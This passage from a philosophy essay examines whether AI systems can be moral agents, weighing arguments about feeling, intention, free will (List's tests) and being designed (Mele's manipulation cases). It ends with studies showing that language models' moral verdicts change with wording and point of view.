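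These are good examples, but nearly all of them involve people who have felt *something*. The man has probably been humiliated at some point, and the person who has never grieved has been sad. Véliz can accept such cases because she only requires some experience of pain and pleasure. Semler anticipates this reply with the case of Ambre, who has been sad but never depressed. A depressed person could fairly object if Ambre claimed to understand depression just by extrapolating from her own sadness, so any understanding she has must come from somewhere else. This shows that having felt something similar isn't enough for understanding, but not that Ambre could have understood depression if she had never felt anything.

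On premise (2), Semler also concedes that some ways people hold each other responsible may require consciousness, especially those that depend on guilt and shame, or on the idea that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. So Semler makes a better case that an unfeeling machine could understand right and wrong than that it could deserve blame for doing wrong. But Véliz doesn't fully defend premise (2) either. She allows that robots might one day have desires and values of their own, but says this would depend on their ability to feel, and perhaps on having something like a body, rather than on their skill at computing.

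Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, objects to requiring inner states for moral agency because no one can check whether they are present. This is the problem of other minds. A surgeon who opens a skull sees a brain but no beliefs or feelings, and people attribute these to each other from what they say and do. Tollon argues that if moral agents had to have verifiable inner states, humans would not qualify either, and no acceptable theory can exclude them. He therefore prefers a functionalist account that relies on what an observer can see.

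This confuses having an inner state with being able to prove it. A patient can have a headache that no doctor can detect, and Véliz requires moral agents to feel, not to prove that they feel. People also have evidence of each other's feelings besides behaviour, because they have similar bodies and brains, and each knows from their own case that such a body can come with feelings. A language model has learned from human writing how people talk about pain, so its statement that something hurts is much weaker evidence than the same words from a child. Véliz admits she can't prove that algorithms feel nothing, but she can't prove it about rocks either, and she thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who says that algorithms feel.

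Tollon's point is still a problem for anyone certain of premise (2). If responsibility requires feeling, and no one can tell whether a sophisticated machine feels, the critic can say that no one would be justified in blaming it, which is a weaker claim than that it could not deserve blame.

### Intentions and commitments

Some critics focus less on whether a machine can feel than on whether it can intend to act. Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, sets out five conditions for behaviour to count as an action open to moral assessment. The agent must have mental states, including an intention to act; it must do something outwardly; its mental states must cause what it does; its behaviour must have an effect on the world; and the effect must be on someone who can be helped or harmed. Johnson thinks computers can easily meet all but the first. For example, a computer's internal states can cause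 it to send a signal that turns off a life-support machine. But they aren't mental states, and she argues that even if they were, none of them would be an intention to act.

Johnson illustrates what machines lack with an example of two men. John has certain beliefs and desires about Mary, picks up a gun and shoots her. Jack has the same beliefs and desires, and a gun within reach, but does nothing. John formed an intention to act and Jack didn't, a difference Johnson traces to their freedom. She admits that this freedom is "somewhat mysterious", but thinks morality makes no sense without it.

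Johnson doesn't think computers are morally neutral. Suppose a child steps on a landmine many years after a war and dies. No one detonated the mine, but it is not like a falling rock, because someone designed it to explode under pressure and someone else buried it. Johnson calls such things *moral entities*, and she thinks that designer, device and user act together. The same would be true of a program that spreads a worm and learns as it goes, until neither its designer nor its user knows how it gets into other computers. Their ignorance means that they did something risky, not that the program is an agent. On this view, the hospital's program did not act separately when it ranked the woman with the heart attack low, and the ranking was part of what the company and the hospital did to her.

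This is a sensible account of landmines, and perhaps of the ranking program, but it doesn't support Johnson's conclusion that computers "can never be" independent moral agents. She considers the reply that some computer systems are also non-deterministic, meaning that their present state doesn't fix what they do next. She answers that we can't know whether they are non-deterministic in the way that humans are. But then we also can't know that no computer will ever be free in the way that matters. She also stresses that computers will always be products of human decisions, but this is the objection from being designed, which needs separate support.

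Tollon accuses Johnson of arguing in a circle: computers can't be moral agents because they can't perform moral actions, and they can't perform moral actions because they aren't moral agents. This isn't quite fair, since Johnson denies that they can perform such actions on the grounds that they lack freedom. Tollon's better criticism is that Johnson assumes people are free only if their choices are not determined, which is controversial. *Compatibilists* hold that a choice can be both free and determined. They would expect to find some further difference between John and Jack, for instance that Jack was more afraid of prison or had never made a plan. If intending is mostly a matter of having a plan, as Semler suggests it may be, engineers can reasonably hope to build machines that intend.

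Keshet gives a more definite account of what machines lack, one that doesn't depend on indeterminism. Keshet holds that responsibility requires an agent with commitments of its own. Such an agent must have states that are about things in their own right, and it must be able to take its actions as its own. Keshet thinks that this is all the free will that responsibility requires, and that language models don't have it.

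Keshet argues that responsibility requires commitment by contrasting a man who deliberately deceives someone with a man who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. The deceiver has committed himself to a course of action and can be asked to answer for it. Keshet then explains what it means for a state to be about something in its own right by comparing a person who thinks there is a dog in the yard with a thermometer that shows 22°C. If there is no dog, the person is mistaken. If the temperature is really 15°C, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake, because the number only means something to the people who read it.

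Keshet's argument that language models lack what responsibility needs rests on how they work. Developers train a model to predict the next word or word fragment, and the model writes by repeatedly calculating the probabilities of the possible next ones and drawing one. Keshet thinks "reasoning" models are no different in principle. Such a model may produce several candidate answers and select the most frequent, but it doesn't treat them as competing reasons or endorse the one it selects. A model may also say that people ought to keep their promises and later write a justification for breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding.

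A functionalist will answer that a mental state is defined by what it does, so anything with the right internal organisation has it. Keshet replies that matching a person's outputs doesn't show that a model's states mean anything *to it*. But functionalists also care about how the states inside a system cause each other. On this point Keshet says only that no organisation is sufficient unless the states also have meaning for the system, which functionalists deny. Keshet tells compatibilists that determinism is not the problem. The objection is that a free agent has to respond to reasons, whereas statistical correlations govern what a model does.

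The engineers' reply has some force here. They can give a model a lasting record of what it has said it will do, train it to keep to that record, and have it revise or withdraw earlier statements that conflict. (Keshet's description of training is also incomplete, since developers now let models generate their own answers during training and reinforce the ones that score well.) If making a commitment means behaving in these ways, Keshet's argument doesn't show that a machine couldn't make one. If the commitment must also mean something to the machine, no engineering will satisfy Keshet, and the dispute is very close to the one about consciousness. The claim that statistics leave no room for reasons is different, because we can ask what best explains a system's behaviour.

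### A test for free will

Christian List, one of the two philosophers from whom Dai took the definition of an agent, has worked out a test of this kind. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, starts from the ordinary notion of free will that a judge uses to distinguish a planned crime from harm that someone does while sleepwalking. The judge doesn't ask whether the accused could have broken the laws of nature, or had control over everything that formed their character. List thinks that a person, an animal or a machine has free will if it meets three conditions, and he gives a test for each:

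- *Intentional agency.* The system acts in pursuit of goals in the light of how it represents the world. The test is whether we explain its behaviour better by citing its beliefs and goals than by describing only its mechanism.
- *Alternative possibilities.* There is more than one thing the system could do. The test is whether a good explanation of its behaviour has to assume that it had several options, evaluated them and chose one.
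- *Causal control.* The system's beliefs, goals and intentions make the difference to what it does. For example, my intention to vote yes is what makes the difference to my raising my arm if I wouldn't have raised it without the intention, and would still have raised it with the intention in slightly different circumstances.

List borrows the idea from Daniel Dennett, who held that anything we can usefully predict by treating it as an agent *is* an agent. But List treats a successful explanation only as evidence of agency. Physicists believe in gravity because it explains so much, but gravity is more than a good explanation, and List thinks the same is true of agency. He doesn't include consciousness among his conditions because he thinks a being could in principle choose without experiencing anything, or have experiences without ever choosing.

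One objection is that computers run deterministic programs, so a computer can only do one thing next. List replies that this depends on the level at which we describe the computer. Suppose a machine has four exact states, A, B, C and D, and a fixed rule takes it from A to C and from B to D. A coarser description counts A and B as the same state, "at the fork", and calls C "going left" and D "going right". The machine's exact state determines which way it goes, but in the coarser description a machine at the fork may go either way. List argues that beliefs and choices exist only at a coarse level of description, in people as well as machines, so an agent needs alternatives at that level.

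The coarse description may leave out what settles which option an agent takes. List answers that we can't explain what agents do without this description, and he thinks that is a good enough reason to take seriously the possibilities it allows. Kokko's *How to Amend Christian List's Theory on Free Will* raises a different objection, that List doesn't show how indeterminism is compatible with free will. If everything about the machine as an agent fits equally well with going left and going right, which way it goes seems to be a matter of luck. Johnson has the same difficulty with John and Jack. Compatibilists who don't require alternative possibilities can avoid it.

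A route planner that sends a driver by the ring road fails the test, for the same reason that List gives for excluding thermostats and chess computers. We can explain its output by saying that it takes a map, traffic data and two addresses, and returns the path with the lowest total time. This is simpler than saying that it wants to save time and believes that the high street is busy, and it leaves nothing unexplained, so we have no good reason to call the planner an intentional agent. As for alternatives, there are other routes on the map, but to explain why the planner gave the ring road, we only need to say that it takes 18 minutes and the high street takes 23. We don't have to suppose that the planner faced a choice. As for causal control, the planner's output does depend on its settings, and the route may change if the driver ticks "avoid tolls". But the setting is just another input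 to the calculation, and calling it a goal doesn't improve the explanation.

The line isn't perfectly sharp. List concedes in a note that if we can't state the chess computer's rule without mentioning what it is trying to maximise, we may not have got rid of the idea of choice. The same might apply to "lowest total time".

Suppose a lecturer asks an AI agent to get her to a conference for less than £300. The agent is a language model with a memory and access to the web. The cheap train has sold out, so it looks at flights, but then finds an old message in which she says she has given up flying. It books a coach and puts the times in her calendar.

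- *Is it an intentional agent?* We can explain the booking by saying that the agent was trying to get her there within the budget and had learned that the train was full. This also predicts that it would have booked the train if a seat had been available. In principle, one could instead describe billions of arithmetical operations, but no one could use that description to explain why it booked a coach. So the agent seems to pass.
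- *Did it have alternatives?* If the lecturer asks why it booked a coach and not a flight, a good answer mentions both options and what counted against one of them. The explanation assumes a choice, so the agent passes here too.
- *Did its goals control what it did?* Asking the agent is not enough, since what it says about its reasons may not be what caused the booking. A better test is to change the goal and see whether the booking changes, and then to keep the goal and change something irrelevant, such as the wording of the request. If the agent still books the coach, the goal is probably what made the difference. If a stray comma leads to a flight, it probably wasn't.

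The third test can be run in practice, and different agents may get different results. List says that free will comes in degrees. He also thinks engineers have their own reason to build systems that pass, because a system's actions are easier to explain if its behaviour follows its goals. He doesn't think it matters that the agent did nothing until the lecturer wrote to it. He compares such systems to hibernating animals, whose agency is dormant for part of the year.

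Keshet would object at the first step that the model was only predicting text. List's reply draws on work by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that a system trained only to predict might form beliefs because accurate beliefs help it to predict. They consider it largely an empirical question whether language models have done so. List also cites a study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found internal units in language models that reliably encode where places are and when events happened. This counts against the view that a model contains only relations between words, but it does not show that models have goals. In January 2025, Semler denied that existing systems have beliefs or goals, and he meant this to hold even on accounts that, like Dennett's, rely on how well we can interpret a system's behaviour.

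Frank Martela, a Finnish philosopher and psychology researcher, goes further than List. He argues in *Artificial intelligence and free will* (Martela, 2025) that agents which combine a language model with memory, planning and the means to act already have "functional free will". They set themselves goals, plan how to reach them and adjust the plans as they get feedback. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he examined two agents, one that plays the video game Minecraft and a fictional military drone called Spitenik. He concluded that both meet the three conditions, and told The Debrief that to understand and predict the latest agents, we have to assume they have free will. The fictional drone can show what the conditions imply but is not evidence about any existing machine, so the claim about present systems depends mostly on the Minecraft agent.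 List broadly agrees with Martela's approach but would drop the word "functional" because it suggests an inferior kind of free will.

Even if Martela is right, it doesn't follow that these agents are responsible for anything. List holds that free will is necessary for moral responsibility but not enough. He thinks great apes plausibly have free will but largely lack the capacity for moral thought that responsibility also requires. The travel agent could therefore pass all three tests and still not deserve blame for booking a coach from a company that mistreats its drivers. List only removes one popular reason for believing premise (2).

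Gholami and Hosseini (2026), in *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, accept List's conditions as necessary but deny that they are sufficient even for free will. They think he has described only "functional autonomy", the ability to pursue fixed goals flexibly without constant human intervention, and they place current AI systems at this level. Strong free will, they argue, also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values, and moral responsibility further requires sensitivity to norms and the ability to reflect on one's reasons.

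Some of their criticism of List is mistaken. They say List treats beliefs and goals as convenient summaries with no causal influence, but his third condition requires beliefs and goals to make a causal difference. They also cite experiments in which people more readily attributed free will to beings with emotions such as guilt and pride, but this is evidence about how people use the concept, not about which beings are free. List agrees that his conditions aren't enough for responsibility, so part of the disagreement is over what to call "free will".

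The point about revising goals is more serious. A person can decide that her career is worthless and give it up. The travel agent can switch from the train to the coach, and might refuse to use a stolen credit card, but it isn't obvious that it could reject the goals its training gave it. An engineer could try to build a machine that does, but Gholami and Hosseini would reply that the machine must also *care* about the values that lead it to change, and that caring requires feelings. Véliz makes the same claim about feelings, and Semler's objections to it apply here too.

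They also worry that talk of free machines will help companies avoid blame, because a developer could say that the system decided. Véliz has the same fear about calling algorithms moral agents. The fear is reasonable, but it doesn't show that List is wrong, because the developer's excuse is bad even if List is right. A hospital that let a free but amoral ranking program control its queue would be in much the same position as one that let a chimpanzee do it.

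## Thought experiments about being designed

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä suppose that engineers one day make robots that are conscious, have emotions, reflect on their own values and adopt the ones that reasons best support. They still doubt that such a robot would be responsible for what it did, because it got these capacities by being engineered. If they are right, engineers can't make a robot responsible by building in the capacities that critics say machines lack.

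### Ann and Beth

Hakli and Mäkelä rely on a theory that the philosopher Alfred Mele published in 1995, and on his best-known example. In it, Ann and Beth are philosophers in the same department. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth is just as talented but cares about many things more than philosophy, and has thought hard about why. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out what makes Ann so productive, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and remove any competing ones. Beth knows nothing about this. From then on she works as hard as Ann and loves it, and if she asks herself whether this is a good way to live, she answers as Ann would.

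Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. Autonomy here means governing oneself, and philosophers generally agree that responsibility requires it. Engineers use the word in a much weaker sense. As Tollon points out in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, they call a system autonomous if it can operate without human control, and a drone could do that without anyone thinking it responsible for where its bombs fell.

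The two women's minds are now alike in every relevant way, so if Mele is right, the difference must lie in their past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* compares properties that depend on the past to being a sunburn. Two burns may look the same, but only one caused by the sun is a sunburn.

Mele uses a few technical terms to explain what went wrong in Beth's past. A *pro-attitude* is a desire, value, preference or goal that moves an agent to act. It is *practically unsheddable* if the agent's own psychology stops her from bringing about the conditions in which she could get rid of it or greatly weaken it. It is *compelled*, in Mele's sense, if it is practically unsheddable and she did not arrange this herself. An agent doesn't authentically possess a compelled pro-attitude. But if a smoker pays a hypnotist to give her a permanent loathing of cigarettes,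 the loathing is still her own, because she arranged it.

The brainwashers destroyed values Beth already had, but a new robot has none to destroy, so Hakli and Mäkelä need Mele's extension of the argument to newly created agents. Mele imagines a devil who creates an agent with unsheddable pro-attitudes already in place, along with reasons for identifying with them. The agent had no earlier control over its mental life for the devil to override, but Mele calls these attitudes compelled too.

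Beth's story is about autonomy, and no one wants to blame her for working hard. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, describe a later case of Mele's that is about blame. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger he had some misgivings about his cruelty, and he set out to get rid of them. Sally is one of the kindest people alive until, one night, a team of psychologists replaces her values with Chuck's. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, but she sees no good reason not to act on it if she can get away with it, and she kills him that afternoon. Many people would blame Chuck for his murders but not Sally for hers.

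Some philosophers would blame Sally as well. Harry Frankfurt held that a manipulator may give someone a whole new character, and that the person is then responsible for what that character leads them to do. Hakli and Mäkelä themselves say that intuitions carry little evidential weight. This is awkward because they use an intuition about Beth to support the intuition that robots are not moral agents.

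### A robot's first goal

Their argument applies Mele's terms to machines in five steps.

1. A robot without any goal would do nothing. It would not even learn.
2. So someone has to give it a goal before it learns anything, and if we treat the robot as an agent, this goal is one of its pro-attitudes.
3. The goal guides what the robot learns, and therefore what it does later.
4. The robot can't shed the goal and did not arrange to have it, so the goal is compelled.
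5. Conduct that stems from a compelled goal is not the robot's own in the way that responsibility requires.

In 2016 Hakli and Mäkelä said they aimed to find support for a common intuition rather than settle whether robots can be responsible. They went further in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), arguing that robots cannot have the kind of autonomy that responsibility requires because they are products of engineering. They also argued that robots cannot acquire a share of responsibility by joining a group with people.

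Reinforcement learning, which trains a machine by giving it points for what it does, is their main example. Suppose a hospital has a robot that takes meals to patients. At each step the robot is in some situation *s* and takes some action *a*, and a reward function *R* says how many points this earns. The robot learns a policy, π, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Training searches for the policy that maximises

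E[R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(sₙ, aₙ)],

where E means the average over everything that might happen by chance when the robot follows π. Learning changes π, but it doesn't change *R*. The designers write *R* before training begins, and they also decide which actions the robot can take and when a trip ends.

Suppose *R* gives 10 points for delivering a meal, and takes away 1 for each minute and 50 for bumping into someone. The short route through the waiting room takes three minutes, and the robot bumps into someone on one trip in twenty, so a trip earns 10 − 3 − 2.5 = 4.5 points on average. The long route takes five minutes and is always empty, so it earns 10 − 5 = 5, and the robot learns to go that way. If the designers had set the collision penalty at 20, the short route would have earned an average of 10 − 3 − 1 = 6 points, and the robot would have learned to go through the waiting room,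 bumping into someone about once every twenty trips.

No one told the robot which route to take, and its designers may not have known which it would choose. Hakli and Mäkelä say this makes no difference. Whether the robot is considerate depends on a number that other people chose and that it can't reconsider. Even if the designers added an action that rewrote *R*, the robot would learn to take it only if doing so earned points, not because it had come to think that 20 was too small a penalty for knocking someone over.

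It is less clear that the robot *wants* *R*, as step 2 requires. Once training is over, the engineers can delete *R*, and the robot will go on delivering meals by the same route. They used *R* to mark its work, and a pupil who learns from marks doesn't necessarily care about them. Hakli and Mäkelä could reply that training must have left the robot with *some* pro-attitude, and that others produced that attitude before the robot had any control over its mental life. But then someone would have to find out what the attitude is and whether the robot could shed it, and they couldn't do that by inspecting *R*.

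### Values from text and feedback

This gap is wider for a language model. Its developers choose the objectives for both text prediction and later training on feedback, as the meal robot's designers chose its objective. But when a model advises someone to admit a mistake at work, it draws on what a huge number of people have written about honesty. The developers may have encouraged honest answers, but they did not select most of what the model absorbed in the way the dean selected Beth's new values.

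It is also hard to say whether a model can shed its values. A user may persuade it in one conversation that loyalty matters more than honesty, but this doesn't change the model's weights, and the next user will find it as honest as before. In one sense its values are too easy to shed, since a stranger can sometimes get it to drop them by asking it to play a character. Mele, however, asks whether the agent can bring about the change *itself*. Developers could let a model choose some of its own training material, and it might then become more honest because it had decided to. Its decision would reflect values it already had, but so would a person's decision to become more patient.

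*Artificial Persons* (2026) considers the objection that a language model can't be autonomous because its training disposes it towards certain values. The paper accepts that training probably does this to any model able to write a comprehensible document, but replies that a conception of autonomy that excluded such models would be too demanding for natural persons as well. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that an autonomous agent must get its values from nowhere, but Hakli and Mäkelä object to values that the agent can't shed, and many people do abandon the outlook they grew up with.

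### Genes and upbringing

Even so, people can't abandon many of the desires and habits they were given. Humans can't help wanting sugar and salt, an example from Gudmunsen's *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023), and they didn't choose to want them. Parents then add to what genes supply. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, argues that people programme each other through praise and blame, starting long before a child can see why cruelty is wrong. This "weak programming" leaves a person able to change course, and she accepts that sufficiently complex robots are weakly programmed too. So if people are responsible despite their programming, such robots can be as well.

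Gogoshin's conclusion is about a modest kind of responsibility, the ability to behave reliably in line with moral norms. She contrasts it with a more demanding kind that raises questions of desert, and the argument against machine ethics is about desert. But her comparison doesn't depend on her account of responsibility. Anyone who says robots can't deserve blame because others made them what they are has to explain why people can.

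Hakli and Mäkelä anticipate this objection. They accept that outside influences may determine a person's character, but say that the kind of determination matters. People seem to treat some histories differently from others. The philosopher Gary Watson discussed the case of Robert Harris, who murdered two boys with extreme callousness and whose life had consisted almost entirely of abuse, youth detention and prison. Readers who learn about Harris's past often become less sure how far to blame him. But Hakli and Mäkelä want to say that robots aren't responsible at all, and readers don't usually conclude that about Harris.

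Hakli and Mäkelä don't limit that effect to determination by another agent, since they say that their argument doesn't require other agents to have programmed the robot. They are following Mele, who thinks it would make no difference if Beth had walked through an electrical field that happened to change her values in the same way. But this means giving up the natural way to distinguish Beth's case from evolution, which is that the dean had plans for Beth, whereas evolution has no plans for anyone.

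Mele may well be right about Beth, because the field would have wiped out values she had formed through years of reflection. A robot on its first day has no such values, and neither does a newborn baby. If an attitude is compelled whenever the agent can't shed it and didn't arrange to have it, whatever its source, then the fear of pain and the need for company are compelled too. Much of human conduct stems from these, and under step 5 no one would be responsible for it.

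Hakli and Mäkelä might say instead that people can shed most of what they start with. They describe a soldier's son who adopts his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of bloodshed he grows uneasy, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that we can even imagine a robot doing this. But they began by granting robots every capacity that moral agency requires, including the capacity to reflect on their values and adopt better ones. A robot with that capacity could give up everything except some basic goal, and the son presumably kept some basic goals too, such as getting food and other people's good opinion.

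Someone can hold without outright contradiction that the kind of determination matters and that its source need not be an agent. But they must then find another difference between building a robot and having a baby. That difference can't be that engineers bypass the robot's powers of reflection, because neither the robot nor the baby has any at the start. It would be simpler to return to the natural answer that the source must be an agent.

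### Diana and Ernie

A case in Mele's later work tests this answer. In a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature allow only one future, a goddess, Diana, assembles a zygote in a woman, Mary. Diana knows everything about the state of the universe, and works out that the zygote will grow into a man, Ernie, who in thirty years will think carefully, judge it best to do a certain thing, and do it. She makes him so that this will happen. Ernie is sane and well informed and has excellent self-control, and any values he can't shed play no part in moving him to do it.

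Mele uses the case to set out what he calls the zygote argument:

- Because of the way Diana produced his zygote, Ernie is not responsible for anything.
- As far as responsibility is concerned, there is no significant difference between how Ernie's zygote came to exist and how any normal zygote does in a deterministic universe.
- So no one in a deterministic universe is responsible for anything.

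Mele is undecided about the first claim, so he doesn't endorse the conclusion. He thinks that compatibilists, who see no conflict between determinism and responsibility, should reject the first claim and say that Ernie is responsible. De Marco and Cyr explain why it is hard for compatibilists to excuse Ernie. Compatibilists can excuse Sally because the psychologists bypassed her capacities, but Diana had finished her work before Ernie had any capacities to bypass.

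This is a problem for Hakli and Mäkelä, whose argument depends on Mele's theory. Ernie is as thoroughly designed as anyone could be, but his action doesn't come from a compelled attitude, so he meets the conditions that Mele proposed on the compatibilists' behalf. By that standard, having a goal it can't abandon counts against a robot's being responsible, but having a designer does not. If engineers made a robot that could abandon any goal they had given it, Hakli and Mäkelä's 2016 argument would not apply to it.

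In *The Zygote Argument remixed* (2011), Fischer argues that Diana's plans are irrelevant to whether Ernie is responsible. He begins with a couple, John and Mary, who conceive Ernie by accident when their contraception fails. No one would think this affects whether Ernie is responsible for what he does at thirty. It also would not matter if they had wanted a child, hoped for a particular sort of child, or even chosen the moment of conception in the belief that it would make him act in a certain way thirty years later.

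In another version, Mary stays overnight at a clinic where a random-number generator decides which of two women will receive a zygote. It picks Mary, and a robot with no goals of its own implants the zygote. Fischer then changes one detail, so that Diana creeps into the clinic and implants the zygote herself, with her plans for Ernie in mind. The zygote is the same and Ernie lives the same life, so it is hard to see how he could be responsible in one version and not in the other.

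Fischer doesn't claim to have shown that Ernie is responsible. Someone who starts with Diana may come to doubt that anyone is, and someone who starts with John and Mary may conclude that Ernie is too, and he can find nothing in the zygote argument that tells us where to start. He calls this a stalemate. It does weaken the case against robots, though, because it suggests that a designer adds nothing to the worries people already have about determinism. (It helps only a robot with everything that Ernie has, and Ernie is a healthy human adult.)

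Many people feel that Diana makes a difference. De Marco and Cyr report one possible explanation, which is that people blame the manipulator and wrongly infer that the victim is not to blame. It would be easy to make the same mistake about a machine. If the meal robot's makers set the penalty for collisions too low, they are at fault, but this doesn't show that the robot isn't, since two people can both be to blame for one burglary. The philosopher Michael McKenna proposes, more moderately, that people like Beth are fully responsible for what they do but, unlike other people, not for the character that leads them to do it. A designed robot might likewise deserve blame for knocking a patient over, but not for its tendency to hurry.

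### Evolution instead of engineering

Zacharus Gudmunsen thinks being designed does make a difference, and devotes a chapter of his doctoral thesis to working out what it is. By his definition, people design something when they intentionally make or modify a material so that the result has a function, and that function explains a reasonable amount of what the thing does. A scientist who alters one gene in an embryo to protect it against cancer has not designed a person, because the alteration explains very little of how that person will behave. All artificial systems are designed in this sense, even those that learn.

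Gudmunsen argues that Hakli and Mäkelä have answered the wrong objection. They reply that autonomy is compatible with being determined, but Frankfurt and Fischer accept this and still see no relevant difference between a designed agent and an ordinary one. Gudmunsen proposes that an agent does not perform an act autonomously, and can't be responsible for it, if another agent's action is its *causal source*.

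He takes the notion of a causal source from Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias. The causal source of an event is, roughly, the cause most reliably connected with it across different circumstances. If a woman goes home because she has decided to, the source is normally her decision, since she would have stayed if she had decided to stay. If a kidnapper was going to take her home whatever she decided, the source is the kidnapper. Parents are not the source of most of what their children do, because chance and evolution settle a child's genes, and upbringing controls only some of its later behaviour. But engineers usually are the source of what their machines do, because they would have built the machines differently if they had wanted something else.

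Gudmunsen concludes that no existing designed system is autonomous, including the products of machine learning. Sincerely wanting a machine to be free doesn't make it autonomous, because its designers still choose its parts and so the kinds of things it can do. But he thinks a designed agent might be responsible if chance or natural forces, rather than its designers, were the source of what it does. Picking its desires at random from a list wouldn't be enough, because the designers wrote the list, and he suspects that wholly random desires wouldn't produce a coherent agent. He recommends letting artificial organisms evolve, so that what they do comes from evolution and not a designer. If this worked, it would refute premise (2), that no artificial system can be morally responsible.

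The proposal has an odd result when the change in values is accidental. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, who is as kind as Sally until a freak electromagnetic storm passes over her house and changes her values in much the same way. She too wakes up and kills her neighbour. No other agent caused the change, so on Gudmunsen's view Natalie's history does not excuse her, although Sally's history does excuse Sally. He accepts this result for a version of Beth, and compares it to the bad luck of being born in Nazi Germany. But Natalie had only a morning to question her new values, while a child born there had years to question what people taught it. Others resist giving the manipulator so much importance. De Marco (2023) argues that people who think the trouble lies in bypassing a person's capacities get no reason from cases like Natalie's to give the manipulator this importance, and *On the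 manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (2024) raises several challenges for views that do.

It is also doubtful that engineers are always the causal source of what a learning machine does. Hakli and Mäkelä remark in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* that programmers are often surprised by how their programs behave after training, which is one reason people worry about responsibility gaps. Gudmunsen's verdict fits the meal robot, whose route changes when the designers change one number, but it fits the AI travel agent from the earlier example less well. The lecturer's old message about flying, and how the agent interpreted it, seem to explain the coach booking better than anything the developers did. The developers did make the agent responsive to such messages, but a mother who brings up her son to listen to people isn't the source of everything he does after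 listening to someone.

Evolution may not remove the designer either, because whoever builds a simulated world also decides what it takes to survive there. Gudmunsen warns that careless choices at this stage could undermine the organisms' autonomy again. But suppose the builder chooses well, and an evolved care robot has exactly the same program as one that engineers wrote line by line. Both leave a patient lying on the floor. On Gudmunsen's view, only the evolved robot could deserve blame, and the family would have to check the records to find out which one they had. A banknote's history also determines whether it is genuine, but that is because people have agreed to count only notes from certain presses as money. The two robots knew the same things about the patient and could have done the same things to help.

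## What tests and incidents show about current systems

Some of the capacities that responsibility requires affect behaviour, so researchers can look for them in existing machines. The best example is reasons-responsiveness. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza give the best-known account of it in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, and they divide it into two parts. An agent is *receptive* to reasons if it recognises them, and *reactive* if it acts on the ones it recognises.

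Fischer and Ravizza require more of receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, than of reactivity, the capacity to act on them. The reasons a person recognises must form a pattern that other people can understand. A driver who sees a £50 fine as a reason not to park outside a school, but doesn't see a £100 fine as one, fails this requirement. He must also recognise some moral reasons, such as the danger to the children. But his reactivity can be weak. Even if he parks there every day despite the danger, he can still be responsible, as long as some good reason would have made him drive on. Fischer and Ravizza argue that someone who can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any. They apply both requirements to the process that actually produced the act, which must also be the agent's own.

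For answerability, the reasons an agent gives must also be the ones that moved it, and not ones that merely sound good afterwards.

Each condition suggests an experiment. If a machine recognises moral reasons, its verdict on a case should stay the same when a researcher changes only the wording, and should change when an important fact changes. If it acts on moral reasons, a strong enough reason to stop should make it stop. And if the reasons it gives are its own, taking one of them away should affect what it does. (List's condition that an agent's goals control its behaviour calls for much the same test.)

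### Whether moral verdicts survive rewording

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, put 22 realistic dilemmas to several language models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. In dilemmas where breaking a moral rule would do more good than keeping it, the models usually favoured doing nothing, a preference psychologists call *omission bias*, and did so more strongly than the people.

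In a second experiment, with 490 people, all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", even when the researchers reworded the question so that "no" recommended the opposite. If a woman asked such a model whether she should tell her sister about an affair, it might answer no, and it might also answer no if she asked whether she should keep the affair from her sister. A preference for doing nothing could be a cautious moral view, but this tendency couldn't be, because the action it recommends changes with the wording. People's answers stayed relatively stable across the reworded versions, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

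Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to affect models' answers. They concluded that earlier findings about the moral judgments of language models were not reliable.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) ran a much larger test in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and used a language model to rewrite the posts in eleven ways while keeping the underlying conflict. Four other models then gave 129,156 verdicts on who was at fault. Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, flipped 7.5% of the verdicts. That is about what chance would produce, because the models gave a different verdict on 4% to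 13% of posts when asked the same question again. But changing the point of view, for example by telling the narrator's story in the third person, flipped 24.3% of the verdicts.

How the model was asked mattered even more. For a smaller set of cases, the researchers varied the order of verdict and explanation, moved the instructions, or gave no instructions and let the model reply freely. Only 35.7% of the verdicts matched across the three methods.

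That last figure probably exaggerates the instability, because another model sorted the free replies into five categories, and two people who tried the same task agreed on only 66% of the replies. Some of the other edits may have given the models real evidence. If a narrator adds "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", blaming them more isn't obviously a mistake. Verdicts also flipped most often in ambiguous cases, especially those where no one was clearly at fault, and a careful person might waver over these too. Flips caused by a change in point of view are harder to excuse, since who tells a story doesn't affect who behaved badly in it.

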